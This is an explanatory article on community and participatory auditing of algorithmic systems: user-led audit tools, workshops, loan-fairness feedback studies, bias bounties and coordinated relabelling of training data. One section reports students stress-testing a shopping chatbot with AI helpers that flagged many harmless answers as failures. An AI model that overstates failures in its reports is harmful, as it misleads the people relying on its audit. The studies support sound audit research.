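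Lam and colleagues tried the tool with 17 people without technical backgrounds. The participants found problems that expert audits had already found in Perspective, and others that had received less attention. For example, Perspective missed veiled hate that reinforces a stigma, and it over-flagged reclaimed slurs. Stanford HAI makes the slightly stronger claim that expert auditors had been unaware of some of the topics.

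The participants also disagreed with each other. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when it was used as an insult, while others didn't want it used in their community at all. A developer who received both reports would still have to decide between them.

### Other ways to gather cases

Wikipedia's editors already leave a record of their judgements, so a tool doesn't have to predict them. *ORES-Inspect* compares what happened to 35.6 million edits from 2019 with the scores they got at the time from ORES, the service that flagged damaging edits. It picks out edits that ORES rated as damaging but nobody undid within a year, and edits that ORES rated as harmless but somebody undid. Editors then review these edits, and find the model's mistakes much faster than by checking edits at random. But ORES may have been right about some of them, because a damaging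 edit can survive for a year if nobody notices it, and patrollers may have undone a newcomer's work unfairly.

*Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for people to test whether they see certain adverts because of their age or income. A language model invents several people who differ mainly in one respect, and gives each a daily schedule and browsing history. The user can then compare the adverts that websites show to each invented person. In a trial with 15 people, participants were able to test their suspicions, but experts who reviewed the invented people noticed some stereotyping. If an invented poor person also has stereotypical hobbies, the hobbies may explain the adverts instead of the income.

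### WeAudit

Text-to-image generators are harder to audit than toxicity filters because they produce no score to compare with a user's rating. An auditor has to notice a pattern across many pictures and persuade others that it matters. The WeAudit tool helps groups do this. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes its workflow as two connected loops, Investigate and Deliberate, which cover six activities: explore, inspect, reflect, report, discuss and verify.

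Suppose an auditor asks for a picture of a wedding and gets a man and a woman every time. She tries other prompts, such as "newlyweds in a park", and considers who might be harmed and how. She then writes a report with the prompts and pictures. Other auditors discuss whether they see the same problem, and run the prompts themselves to check. If one of them gets a mix of couples, the first auditor may have to investigate whether the wording of her prompt made the difference.

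Auditors can also see worked examples and each other's explorations, which helps people who don't know where to start. The discussion deals with a weakness of IndieLabel, where each person audits alone and a report represents one person's opinion.

In a field study lasting several weeks, WeAudit's users found subtle failures, and AI practitioners said they could act on the reports. But the study tested WeAudit as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the group discussion improved the findings or whether people with a simple reporting form would have done as well.

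### Workshops with queer researchers and Hawaiian teachers

Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, ran a 90-minute workshop for Queer in AI, a network of queer researchers, at a machine-learning conference. The 16 participants split into four groups, and each group examined one hypothetical system:

- a mental-health chatbot for queer young people
- a free chatbot that shows adverts based on what users confide in it
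- a filter that removes sexually explicit images from social media
- a labelling operation whose workers read hateful content for low pay

The groups had 30 minutes to fill in a worksheet that divided harms into four types, which researchers first developed to classify the risks children face online. "Content" covers what a system produces or removes, "conduct" the behaviour it encourages, "contact" the connections it makes or breaks, and "contract" the terms on which people use it. Participants looked for each type at five stages, from the definition of the problem to the evaluation of the finished system.

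All four groups traced harms to decisions developers make before training a model. The group with the image filter asked who had defined "sexually explicit", and by whose standards. The group with the labelling operation pointed out that annotators who don't know queer culture may mark drag performances as harmful, especially if the only choices are "harmful" and "not harmful". The group with the mental-health chatbot listed many dangers but recognised that it might still be worth having for someone with no safe access to a sympathetic therapist.

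The systems were hypothetical, so the participants had no outputs to inspect. They drew on their knowledge of similar products, which was extensive because all of them had a background in AI. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the worksheet may have steered the groups towards similar answers, and say the harms matched ones documented in earlier research. The workshop shows that queer people with technical knowledge can map such harms in half an hour. Because it included no comparison with a non-participatory audit, it doesn't establish that other auditors would have missed them.

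In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues asked what an auditing tool should do. They held four one-hour workshops with 22 public-school teachers on Oʻahu, in Hawaiʻi, where state policy requires schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. All but one had used AI, and half had come across biased output in their work.

The researchers showed participants real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini. One was a maths puzzle for children in Honolulu about picking pineapples, a crop associated with the colonisation of Hawaiʻi. In another, the chatbot played Captain Cook and described his voyages as feats of navigation.

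One of the teachers had used ChatGPT to organize *moʻolelo*, traditional Hawaiian stories, for her classes, and it mixed up two stories about Māui, one about finding the islands and one about catching the sun. Another teacher found that pictures of Hawaiʻi always had people in hula skirts. Zhao and colleagues grouped the teachers' concerns about culture into five types: factual errors, superficial references, a Western view of history, a lack of diversity, and the portrayal of Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past.

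Participants then sketched tools that would identify an answer's sources, show whether it reflected a Western or a Native Hawaiian perspective, and flag problems. Teachers wanted more detail about sources than the links that many chatbots now provide, so that they could trace the genealogy of a piece of knowledge, a central concern in Hawaiian culture.

The tools exist only as designs, and nobody has tested whether they would help teachers catch more errors. The researchers' examples probably also influenced what the teachers asked for. Still, the designs show a limit of tools such as IndieLabel. A person's own reaction can settle whether a comment offends them, but not whether a story about Māui is right. Zhao and colleagues argue that a community should audit such answers together and first decide who is qualified to judge them.

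*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes another approach to community auditing that uses members' ordinary conversations with a chatbot. This approach records what people wanted from a conversation and whether they thought they got it, so the evidence doesn't depend on examples that a researcher picked for a workshop.

### Sharing the audit with AI

Thinking of good tests and writing up the results is hard work, and AI can do some of it. Park and colleagues built a system in which one AI program suggests tests, a second flags possible failures and a third drafts the report. The human auditor decides which tests to run and what to submit.

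Seventy-one students tried it, most of whom had never done this kind of testing. They spent 12 minutes looking for failures in a shopping chatbot with the AI's help and 12 minutes without it, in varying order. They could look for bias, for instance by sending the same request twice and changing only a detail about the shopper, or for dangerous advice, invented facts and other faults.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
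|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 248 | 310 |
| Tests that exposed a failure | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average number of strategies per person | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Tests rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the AI, a statistically significant increase. But 35 of the 71 students found nothing in either session. The AI helped individuals try more approaches, but as a group, the students covered every type of failure and every strategy even without it.

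The students accepted most of what the AI proposed. It flagged a possible failure in 275 of the 310 tests, and in 264 of those the student recorded the same type of failure. Students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Yet only 51 tests counted as successful, so at least 224 of the flags were for tests that had not exposed the failure they were meant to expose. Some of these flags may have caught real but minor problems, but several students complained that the AI flagged harmless answers.

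This result is worrying for community review, which is supposed to record people's own judgement. If members of an affected group approved AI-written reports as readily as these students did, a developer would receive the AI's opinion presented as the community's. The students were not auditing a system that had harmed them, so people with more at stake might check more carefully. The AI helpers and the shopping chatbot all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and an AI may overlook failures it is prone to itself.

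### Do affected people find what experts miss?

Users sometimes find problems that professionals missed. They noticed bias in Twitter's cropping software that the company's own tests had not revealed. Shen and colleagues describe a company that spent months removing racial and gender bias from a program that captions images. The company learned only after releasing the program that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

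These examples can't show how often users do better than experts, because each begins with a failure that experts missed. If a company's testers fix a problem before launch, nobody finds out whether users would have noticed it.

The IndieLabel study comes closest to a systematic comparison with expert audits. Lam and colleagues chose Perspective partly because experts had already audited it, and their 17 participants found some of the same problems as the experts and some new ones. But the experts had worked at a different time and with different methods, and the study compared kinds of problem rather than individual errors. It therefore gives no figure for how much the findings overlapped or how many of the experts' findings the participants missed.

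False alarms are hard to define in this set-up because IndieLabel treats the user's opinion as the standard, so any genuine disagreement between the user and the filter counts as the filter's mistake. The *ModelCitizens* experiment was circular in the same way because it scored models against the ingroup's own labels.

A fairer test would give community members and experts the same model and the same number of hours, mix their findings together, and ask other community members to judge them without knowing who found what. Smith and colleagues used a similar blind review to compare disabled annotators with GPT-4o. None of the audits described here compared community members with experts in this way, or compared affected people with an automated test of the same system.

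### What happened to the reports

At least three of the four Twitter audits led to some change or official response. That success rate is not typical, because Li and colleagues deliberately picked high-profile cases, and publicity was a major reason companies and regulators reacted.

Audits organised by researchers have fewer documented effects. Stanford HAI's article on IndieLabel describes reports that users can share with developers, but mentions no change to Perspective as a result of the trial. Reports from the later public version go to the AI Vulnerability Database, a collection of known flaws in AI systems, but developers don't have to respond to them. Practitioners who read WeAudit's reports were interested in using them, but that doesn't show that any model was fixed.

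Part of the difficulty is that the reports leave out information evaluators need. Park and colleagues showed their students' findings to four people who evaluate AI systems for online retailers. Besides a list of failures, the evaluators wanted to know what the students had tested without finding a problem, and whether they could repeat a test that had exposed a problem to check that a fix had worked. A screenshot on social media rarely provides either kind of information.

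Companies have their own reasons for not acting. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies that had involved users in audits. The practitioners mentioned the risk of bad publicity, legal and privacy concerns, and commercial pressures that discourage protecting small groups. They also struggled to recruit people with the relevant experience, and to guide them without passing on the company's own blind spots. When many users reported on the same system, counting votes could hide the problem the audit was meant to find.

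Even without an immediate fix, some practitioners had used the reports as evidence when arguing with colleagues that the company should spend more on fairness.

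## Turning objections into changes in the model

Somebody has to translate an objection such as "this decision is unfair" into a labelled example or a number to adjust before a training procedure can use it.

Suppose a model rejects a loan application and a reviewer calls the rejection unfair. The most direct translation has three steps:

1. Flip the outcome on the application from "reject" to "approve".
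2. Add the application, with its new outcome, to the training data.
3. Train the model again.

The new model will be slightly more likely to approve similar applications, although the added example doesn't include the reason the rejection was wrong. A reviewer who wants to be more specific can adjust the feature weights, for instance by making income count for more and age for less. The developer also has to choose between retraining one model on everybody's feedback and giving each reviewer a personal model.

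Flipping an outcome changes what the labels mean. Loan data usually record whether a borrower had trouble repaying, whereas a flipped label records whether a reviewer thinks someone should get a loan. It also matters which outcome the system flips. If the model rejected someone who had repaid, flipping the repayment record instead of the model's decision would teach the model that the rejection was right.

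### Feedback on loan applications

Researchers at the University of Glasgow and the technology company Fujitsu tested these methods in the two studies of *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, which they first published in 2023 and revised in 2024. In the first study, 58 people without a background in AI spent 20 minutes reviewing a model's decisions on loan applications. They could choose from 1,000 applications and mark each decision "fair" or "unfair". Forty-nine of them also changed feature weights. The participants did not see how their feedback affected the model.

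The researchers then pooled the feedback and retrained the model in three ways, using all the labels, only the "unfair" labels, or all the labels together with the new feature weights. They added applications labelled "fair" to the training data with their outcomes unchanged, and those labelled "unfair" with their outcomes flipped. They also increased the influence of the feedback, because the 70,000 applications in the original training set would otherwise have swamped it.

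The feature weights had only an indirect effect on how much each feature counted in the model's decisions. The model was an XGBoost classifier, which combines many decision trees, and XGBoost uses such weights to set how likely it is to consider each feature while building a tree.

| Shared model, first study | Before | All labels | "Unfair" labels only | Labels and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
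| Accuracy | 66.59% | 66.11% | 64.95% | 65.53% |
| Demographic parity ratio: gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Demographic parity ratio: marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Demographic parity ratio: age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Equal opportunity gap: gender | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Equal opportunity gap: marital status | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Equal opportunity gap: age | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

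The demographic parity ratio improved by 2% and the equal opportunity gap shrank by 7%, averaged over the three methods and three characteristics. These changes are small because the percentages are relative to the original scores. A 2% improvement raises a ratio of 0.65 to about 0.66. Using only the "unfair" labels improved fairness the most for marital status but also reduced accuracy the most, with about 490 more mistakes on the 30,000 test applications.

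Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, because the test scored the model against repayment records. If participants objected to a decision for reasons unrelated to repayment, a model that followed their wishes would look less accurate.

It is less clear that the participants' judgement produced the gains in fairness. The researchers didn't compare their results with a model retrained on the same number of randomly flipped cases. Random errors in training data can narrow the gaps between groups just by blurring a model's predictions. One gap, the difference between groups in how often an approval turns out to be correct, grew in seven of the nine comparisons.

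The researchers also trained a personal model on each participant's feedback. About a quarter of participants made gender parity worse in their own model. Participants' age, gender and ethnicity did not predict whether their feedback helped.

### When people could see the effects

One explanation for the modest results was that participants could not see how their feedback affected the model. In the second study, 66 people reviewed 100 applications, and the system retrained a participant's personal model each time they called a decision unfair or changed a weight. It then showed the new accuracy, demographic parity ratio and average odds difference. Participants could undo their last change if they disliked its effects.

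Afterwards, the researchers again pooled the feedback into a shared model:

| Shared model, second study | Before | "Unfair" labels only | Labels and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Demographic parity ratio: gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Demographic parity ratio: marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Demographic parity ratio: age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

With labels alone, parity improved for marital status but fell for gender and age. Adding the participants' feature weights left all three ratios lower than before. The comparison between the studies gives no sign that showing people fairness scores leads them to improve those scores. It also doesn't show that seeing the effects made people's feedback worse, because the studies used different training data and samples of applications.

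Pooling itself caused some of the loss in fairness. The average odds difference for age improved by 5% to 7% on average in the personal models, but worsened in the shared models by 13% with labels alone and by 24% with labels and weights.

### What people meant by "unfair"

The researchers offer several explanations, though they didn't test them. One is that many participants cared about whether applicants could afford the loan. In the first study, more people adjusted car ownership than any other feature. Thirty-nine people changed its weight, by an average of −63%, while those who adjusted income roughly quadrupled its weight. Gender and age were also common choices, but fewer than half of the participants adjusted either. A person who wants decisions to follow income more closely may widen the gap between age groups, because younger people tend to earn less.

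Participants also had different ideas of fairness. Before the second study, 31 of the 66 participants chose the statement that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them. Another 25 said that protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged, and 9 said that similar people should get similar treatment. Demographic parity fits the second view but not necessarily the others, so the researchers also tested how often a decision stayed the same when they changed only the applicant's gender, marital status or age. This rate rose slightly for marital status and hardly changed for gender and age.

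Contradictory feedback was another problem. Everyone saw the applications in the same order, so many people judged the same ones. If one person in the first study called a rejection fair and another called it unfair, the shared training set contained the same application twice with opposite outcomes. Extra copies of a few applications also gave the model little new information.

Many participants found the task hard. They complained that the screen was confusing or that they had too little time. The researchers now recommend allowing at least an hour.

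The researchers recruited participants for both studies through Prolific and did not select them for having been treated badly by a lender, so the results concern feedback from the general public. People whom a lender had wrongly refused might notice different problems, or agree more about what was wrong, but these results don't show whether they would.

### An earlier study with feature weights

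The same line of research had already shown how much individual feedback can vary. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, designed their software with 12 people who had applied for loans, then tested it with 388 people recruited online. Their model learned from 1,000 real loan decisions and treated foreigners worse than citizens. Its demographic parity ratio for nationality was 0.718, compared with 0.854 in those decisions.

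Participants could mark decisions as unfair and change the weight of any feature for a particular application. When the researchers averaged everyone's changes, the ratio rose to 0.814. But when they built a separate model for each of the 230 people who had changed weights, 115 had a better ratio than the original and 115 had a worse one. The improvements were larger than the declines, with an average ratio of 0.91 for the models that improved and 0.63 for those that got worse. This may partly explain why pooling the changes gave a good result even though only half of the individual models improved.

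People probably didn't raise the ratio by finding the cause of the problem. Those who improved it and those who worsened it suggested similar weights for nationality but differed on credit risk, type of loan and joint mortgages, so the change in the treatment of foreigners looks like a side effect. The researchers also applied each application's averaged weights only to that application, so the results don't show how a retrained model would treat new applicants.

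These objections show why label flipping is risky. Although participants objected more often to decisions about foreigners than to decisions about citizens, about 65% of all the "unfair" marks were on approvals, mostly of citizens. A developer who assumes that "unfair" means "this person deserved the loan" would misread most of the objections. Nakao and colleagues didn't flip any outcomes, but a system that did would have turned those approvals into rejections.

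### The bias-bounty algorithm

The loan studies put every objection into the model, whether it helped or not. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose a method that tests each correction before adopting it. A participant has to submit two things:

- a rule, $g$, that picks out a group of people for whom the current model does badly
- a model, $h$, that does better for that group

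The rule and the better model are both programs, and the system runs them on test data that participants can't see. Requiring a rule prevents people from submitting a few hand-picked failures. The better model shows that improvement is possible. A face-recognition system may do badly on blurred photographs, for example, but no model could do better if the photographs don't contain enough detail.

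Let $\mu$ be the group's share of the population and $\Delta$ the amount by which $h$ reduces the error rate within the group. The system adopts the correction if

$$\mu \Delta \geq \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold that the organiser sets in advance. From then on, the system uses $h$ for members of the group and the old model for everybody else.

The product $\mu\Delta$ is exactly the fall in the overall error rate. Write $L(f)$ for the overall error of a model $f$, $L_g(f)$ for its error within the group and $L_{\bar g}(f)$ for its error among everyone else. Before the update, the old model $f_t$ has an error of

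$$L(f_t) = \mu L_g(f_t) + (1-\mu)L_{\bar g}(f_t)$$

The updated model $f_{t+1}$ treats people outside the group as before, so only the first term changes:

$$L(f_{t+1}) = \mu L_g(h) + (1-\mu)L_{\bar g}(f_t)$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$L(f_t) - L(f_{t+1}) = \mu\big(L_g(f_t) - L_g(h)\big) = \mu\Delta \geq \varepsilon$$

This also limits the number of updates. If the original model has an error of $\ell_0$, then after $T$ updates the error is at most $\ell_0 - T\varepsilon$. An error rate can't be negative, so

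$$T \leq \frac{\ell_0}{\varepsilon}$$

With a starting error of 20% and a threshold of 1 percentage point, the system can adopt at most 20 corrections. An organiser who pays participants in proportion to $\mu\Delta$ therefore knows the maximum bill in advance.

In practice, the system has only a sample of test data, so it can't measure $\mu\Delta$ exactly. It accepts a correction if the measured improvement is at least three-quarters of the threshold. Given enough test data, this rule very probably accepts every correction whose true $\mu\Delta$ is at least $\varepsilon$, and none below $\varepsilon/2$. The limit on updates then doubles, to 40 in the example.

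The proof can require a great deal of data. Increasing the number of submissions hardly affects the amount, but halving the threshold multiplies it by eight. For 1,000 submissions, a threshold of 1 point and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 690 million test cases. This is a worst-case figure, and the method may work with far fewer, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

### Why small groups lose out

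Consider a group that makes up 5% of the population, and a correction that cuts its error rate from 30% to 20%. Among 10,000 people, the group has 500 members, and the number of wrong decisions about them falls from 150 to 100. The overall error rate falls by

$$0.05 \times (0.30 - 0.20) = 0.005$$

or half a percentage point. A threshold of 1 point rejects the correction, and so does the more lenient cut-off of 0.75 points for measured improvements. To reach the full threshold, the participant would have to reduce the group's error rate to 10%. If the group made up less than 3.3% of the population, even a model that made no mistakes about its members would fall short.

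The organiser could lower the threshold to half a point, but would then need more test data to tell real improvements from luck. Any method that has to verify a change for a small group has this problem. The bounty also creates an incentive problem, because payment in proportion to $\mu\Delta$ would give ten times as much for the same improvement in a group that made up half the population.

Contests with human judges can have the same fault. Twitter's 2021 contest gave more points for harms that affected more users. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reports that the Algorithmic Justice League, an American advocacy group, objected that this scoring discourages people from looking for harms to small groups such as transgender people. The League also pointed out that the users who had first complained about Twitter's cropping received no reward.

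Kucenko and colleagues searched for programmes up to November 2024 and found only five that paid outsiders to report bias, all run by American organisations. The prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. Entrants to Twitter's contest had to submit code, which keeps out many of the people a system affects. The algorithm requires even more, since participants have to supply a working model. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest software that would let people mark examples of bad decisions and would then try to build the rule and the model for them.

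### Overlapping groups and wrong labels

Groups overlap, so a correction for one can undo an earlier correction for another. If participants first fix the model for women and later for people over 60, the second update also replaces the model for women over 60. After each update, the system therefore checks whether any earlier version did substantially better for a previously corrected group. If so, it returns that group to the earlier version. These repairs also reduce the overall error, so they count towards the same limit on updates.

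The protection is weak for small groups. The proof guarantees only that a group's error rate will not exceed its lowest earlier level by more than $\varepsilon/\mu$. With a threshold of 1 point, this limit is 2 points for a group that makes up half the population but 20 points for a group that makes up 5%.

Groups that nobody has submitted have no protection. In one experiment with Oregon census data, corrections for young and middle-aged people noticeably increased the error for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, whom no submission had yet covered.

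The method also can't repair the dataset. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if the data lack representative members of a group or the information needed to make good predictions about them. It also depends on correct labels. If outsiders have labelled harmless posts in African American English as toxic, the system will reject a filter that rightly leaves them up.

### Two trials with students

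Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified version with 83 students in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams made 15 corrections and reduced the overall error from 27.96% to 16.68%. The first two corrections, a new model for men and a new model for women, brought the error down to 16.98%. Together they replaced the model for everybody, so they were general improvements more than remedies for bias against a group.

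The other 13 corrections together reduced the error by only 0.3 points. One was for people over 30 who worked without pay in a family business. Their error rate fell from 22.6% to 14.5%, but they made up just 0.21% of the data, so the overall error fell by less than 0.02 points. A threshold of 1 point would have accepted only the corrections for men and women. This trial left out the safeguards against overfitting to the test data, so some of the smallest gains may be due to chance.

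Teams that used both automated searches and their own ideas about which groups to examine did better than teams that used automated searches alone. This is informal evidence that people can contribute to the search, though the students took part as a class exercise, not because the model's errors had affected them.

*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial, in which 139 students competed for about a month to improve a model that predicted people's incomes. The teams submitted 6,914 corrections, nearly half of them from one team that had automated the process. The system accepted 20, from 11 teams. The combined model's error was only about 0.01% lower than that of the best single team's model. The trial shows that many people can improve one model without undoing each other's work, but not that the method makes a model much fairer or that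 people without technical training could use it.

### Sending predictions back to the annotators

Sometimes the original labels are at fault, and the annotators can correct them once they see the effects. *Improving Ethical Outcomes with Machine-in-the-Loop* (Biswas, Verma and Barber, 2021) describes an online platform that awards students credentials for skills they show in short essays about their lives. Three annotators, two of them people of colour, had labelled the essays used to train the model.

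The model gave a credential for "working with others" to Black students at a rate of 3.7%, compared with 10.5% for white students. The researchers flagged every credential with a gap of at least 5 points and asked the annotators to reconsider their labels, one demographic group at a time. The annotators noticed that Black students tended to describe working with others in passive terms, while white students described it actively. After the annotators revised the labels and the researchers retrained the model, the rate for Black students rose to 7.4%.

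The observation about writing style identifies a plausible cause of the gap, which an aggregate fairness score could not have revealed. But the annotators knew which gap the researchers wanted them to examine, and nobody checked the new labels independently. The rate could be higher because the annotators read the essays better or because they were more lenient. The students who wrote the essays did not take part in the review.

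### Letting the public choose how to process the data

People can also intervene before there is a decision to object to. Developers make many choices while preparing data, and some affect fairness. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked the public about eight such choices for a model that predicts whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance.

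Four of the choices concerned the model itself. Participants decided which racial groups, if any, to leave out of the training data, whether the model should use race and sex, how to group incomes, and whether to use a simple model or a more complex one. These four choices allow 16,352 different models. The other four concerned how to test the model, including which kind of error matters most for fairness.

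The question about leaving groups out describes something researchers really do. Simson and colleagues cite a review of 59 studies that used COMPAS, a well-known dataset on reoffending. In 38 of them, researchers had dropped data on some racial groups, often for convenience. Simson and colleagues conclude that the public's choices can be better than common practice among developers, and that developers can use them to rule out options most people find unacceptable.

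For each choice, fewer than 10% of participants said they didn't understand the description, although many skipped questions or preferred not to answer. Saying a description is clear is also weak evidence that someone understands the consequences of a choice.

The 517 participants came mainly through a music website, where the questions accompanied a game about spotting AI-generated songs. They lived in many countries, though Americans were over-represented. The researchers did not select them for experience of public health insurance, so this study, like the loan studies, consulted the general public. A developer could put the same eight questions to people who depend on the insurance, and their answers might differ.

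## Coordinated relabelling by a minority, without the developer

Some firms will never ask for feedback. Methods that make a model fairer usually make it less accurate, and a firm may not want to accept that loss. In *Fairness for the People, by the People*, Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues (2025) propose that if such a firm trains its model on data that users supply, members of a minority can agree to change some of the labels they report. The firm's ordinary training procedure may then produce a fairer model.

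The proposal is a form of algorithmic collective action, in which users coordinate changes to their own data to steer a model. Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out the theory in 2023. One person's data has almost no effect on a model that learns from thousands of people, but a coordinated group, or collective, may be able to change it.

### The ideal relabelling

Suppose a firm trains a model on CVs to predict candidates' skills. Majority candidates tend to have degrees, while minority candidates more often learned informally, so the model overlooks many of the minority's skills. Minority members could respond by changing the skills they report.

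Let $\alpha$ be the collective's share of the training data. The firm then trains on a mixture,

$$P_\alpha = \alpha P^* + (1-\alpha)P_0$$

where $P_0$ is the data as users would normally supply it and $P^*$ is the collective's altered data. Each person has features $x$, such as education and experience, and a label $y$, which is 1 for the favourable answer ("has the skill") and 0 otherwise. Let $g(x)$ be the features the same person would have had as a member of the majority. Under the ideal rule, members of the collective leave their features alone and report the label that would be most likely for their majority counterpart:

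$$y \rightarrow \arg\max_{y'} P_0(y' \mid g(x))$$

The collective succeeds to the extent that the model $h$ treats people and their counterparts alike:

$$S(\alpha) = P_0[h(g(x)) = h(x)]$$

For a model that always predicts the most likely label, the theory guarantees that

$$S(\alpha) \geq 1 - \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the average amount by which switching groups would change the probability of a label. If $\tau$ is 0.05, a collective that supplies 30% of the data can count on a success of at least 0.77. One that supplies 3% can count on nothing, because the right-hand side is negative. The guarantee also assumes that the collective is a random sample of all users, which a minority is not. The case for the method therefore rests mostly on experiments.

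The ideal rule is hard to apply because nobody can observe the features a person would have had in another group, and because it would require some majority members to give up a favourable label. Ben-Dov and colleagues assume those members would refuse, so only minority members take part, and they only change labels from 0 to 1.

### Choosing whose labels to flip

The practical version has three steps:

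1. The collective lists its members who have the label 0.
2. It scores each of them on how likely they would be to have the label 1 if they belonged to the majority.
3. The $M$ members with the highest scores report 1 instead.

Ben-Dov and colleagues offer three ways to calculate the score:

- **Rank by probability:** train a model on majority people only, and use its estimate of the member's chance of having the label 1.
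- **Rank by label:** find the $k$ majority people most similar to the member, and count how many have the label 1. If the three nearest have the labels 1, 1 and 0, the score is 2.
- **Rank by distance:** find the $k$ most similar majority people who have the label 1. The closer they are on average, the higher the score.

Members can calculate these scores without knowing anything about the firm's model, but they need the features and labels of some people from the majority, and somebody has to pool the members' own data to rank them. In the experiments, data from ten people in the majority was nearly enough for ranking by probability, though the collective might then need more flips to reach the same level of fairness.

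It is harder to know when to stop flipping labels. Unfairness rises again after a certain number of flips because the disadvantage shifts to the majority. To find out how large a collective has to be, the researchers tried several values of $M$ and reported the lowest unfairness on the test data. A real collective can't search like this, because the firm decides when to train the model and keeps the test data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) partly helps by providing guarantees that a collective can calculate from its own members' data and the number of people in the training set.

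### Why a few labels can matter

The invented numbers below describe 140 job applicants. If most people in an education band report having a skill, the firm's model predicts that everyone in that band has it.

| Formal education | Majority, skilled | Majority, not skilled | Minority, skilled | Minority, not skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Middle | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Low | 0 | 36 | 1 | 14 |

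In the middle band, 11 people report the skill and 13 do not, so the model predicts "skilled" only for the high band. It recognises 92% of the majority's skilled applicants but only 60% of the minority's. In each group, it wrongly credits 10% of the unskilled applicants with the skill. Ben-Dov and colleagues measure unfairness mainly by the average odds error, which is the mean size of the gaps between the groups in these two rates. Here it is (0.32 + 0)/2, or 0.16.

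Now two unskilled minority members in the middle band report that they have the skill. The count becomes 13 skilled to 11 unskilled, so the model predicts "skilled" for all 24 people in the band. It now correctly labels 100% of the majority's skilled applicants and 95% of the minority's, and wrongly labels 28% of the majority's unskilled applicants and 30% of the minority's as skilled. Unfairness falls to (0.05 + 0.02)/2, or 0.035. Judged by the original labels, the model makes 21 mistakes instead of 19, so its error rises from 13.6% to 15.0%.

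The same two flips in the low band would change nothing, because 48 of its 51 members would still report no skill. Flips matter most where the model is nearly undecided. The number of flips needed also grows with the dataset, so with 14,000 applicants in the same proportions, the collective would need 101.

A poster by Ben-Dov and colleagues shows a similar effect. Six label flips reduce unfairness from 0.13 to 0.03 while the error stays at 0.15, though this is in a toy example rather than one of their real datasets.

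### Results on existing datasets

The researchers first used five public datasets and later added a sixth, CivilComments. They changed the labels of a simulated collective, trained a standard model on the altered data and tested it on unaltered data.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups compared | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant reoffended | Race | Criminal records |
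| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Race | Census answers |
| HSLS | A high-school student's exam result | Race | The exam |
| ACS-Income | Income above $50,000 | Race | Census survey answers |
| Waterbirds | Whether an edited photo shows a landbird or a waterbird | Land or water background | The dataset's makers |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Comments that mention "christian" or "muslim" | Hired annotators |

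In a 2026 talk, Ben-Dov and colleagues reported that fairness improved steadily as the collective grew, until about 30% of the minority took part. After that, extra members made little difference. This 30% is a share of the minority, whereas the theory defines $\alpha$ as a share of all the data. If the minority makes up 10% of users, a collective of that size supplies 3% of the data, and not all of its members flip their labels.

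The researchers published their main results as charts without exact figures. Unfairness fell substantially, and accuracy fell only slightly. In the charts for ranking by probability, for example, the error rates for COMPAS all lie within 1.5 percentage points of one another. Flipping randomly chosen labels was the least efficient approach, but none of the three scores was best on every dataset. Ranking by distance worked well on COMPAS but did little better than chance on Waterbirds.

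Two methods that a firm can use achieved perfect fairness, but only with a large increase in error. The collective never achieved it. Among models with only slightly more error than the original, the collective's method did about as well as the firm's.

Ben-Dov and colleagues also prove that relabelling can fail completely. In their example, the majority is far larger than the minority, and the people with each label form well-separated clusters. The model's dividing line fits the majority but runs through the middle of both minority clusters. The model classifies the majority perfectly and the minority no better than chance, so unfairness is (0.5 + 0.5)/2, or 0.5, whichever labels the minority reports. Relabelling may also fail when the two groups qualify in different ways. If majority managers have degrees and minority managers have practical experience, the majority's records are of little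 use in predicting which minority candidates deserve the label 1.

All this evidence comes from simulations on existing datasets. There appears to have been no field test, so nobody knows whether a real minority could recruit enough members, rank them and get the right ones to change their labels.

### Who controls the labels

In the simulations, people rewrite labels that they often couldn't change in real life, such as a defendant's criminal record or a student's exam results. Hired annotators supply the labels in toxicity datasets such as CivilComments, so speakers of African American English couldn't use this method to correct a filter trained on those labels. They would have some influence if a platform trained its filter on users' own reports.

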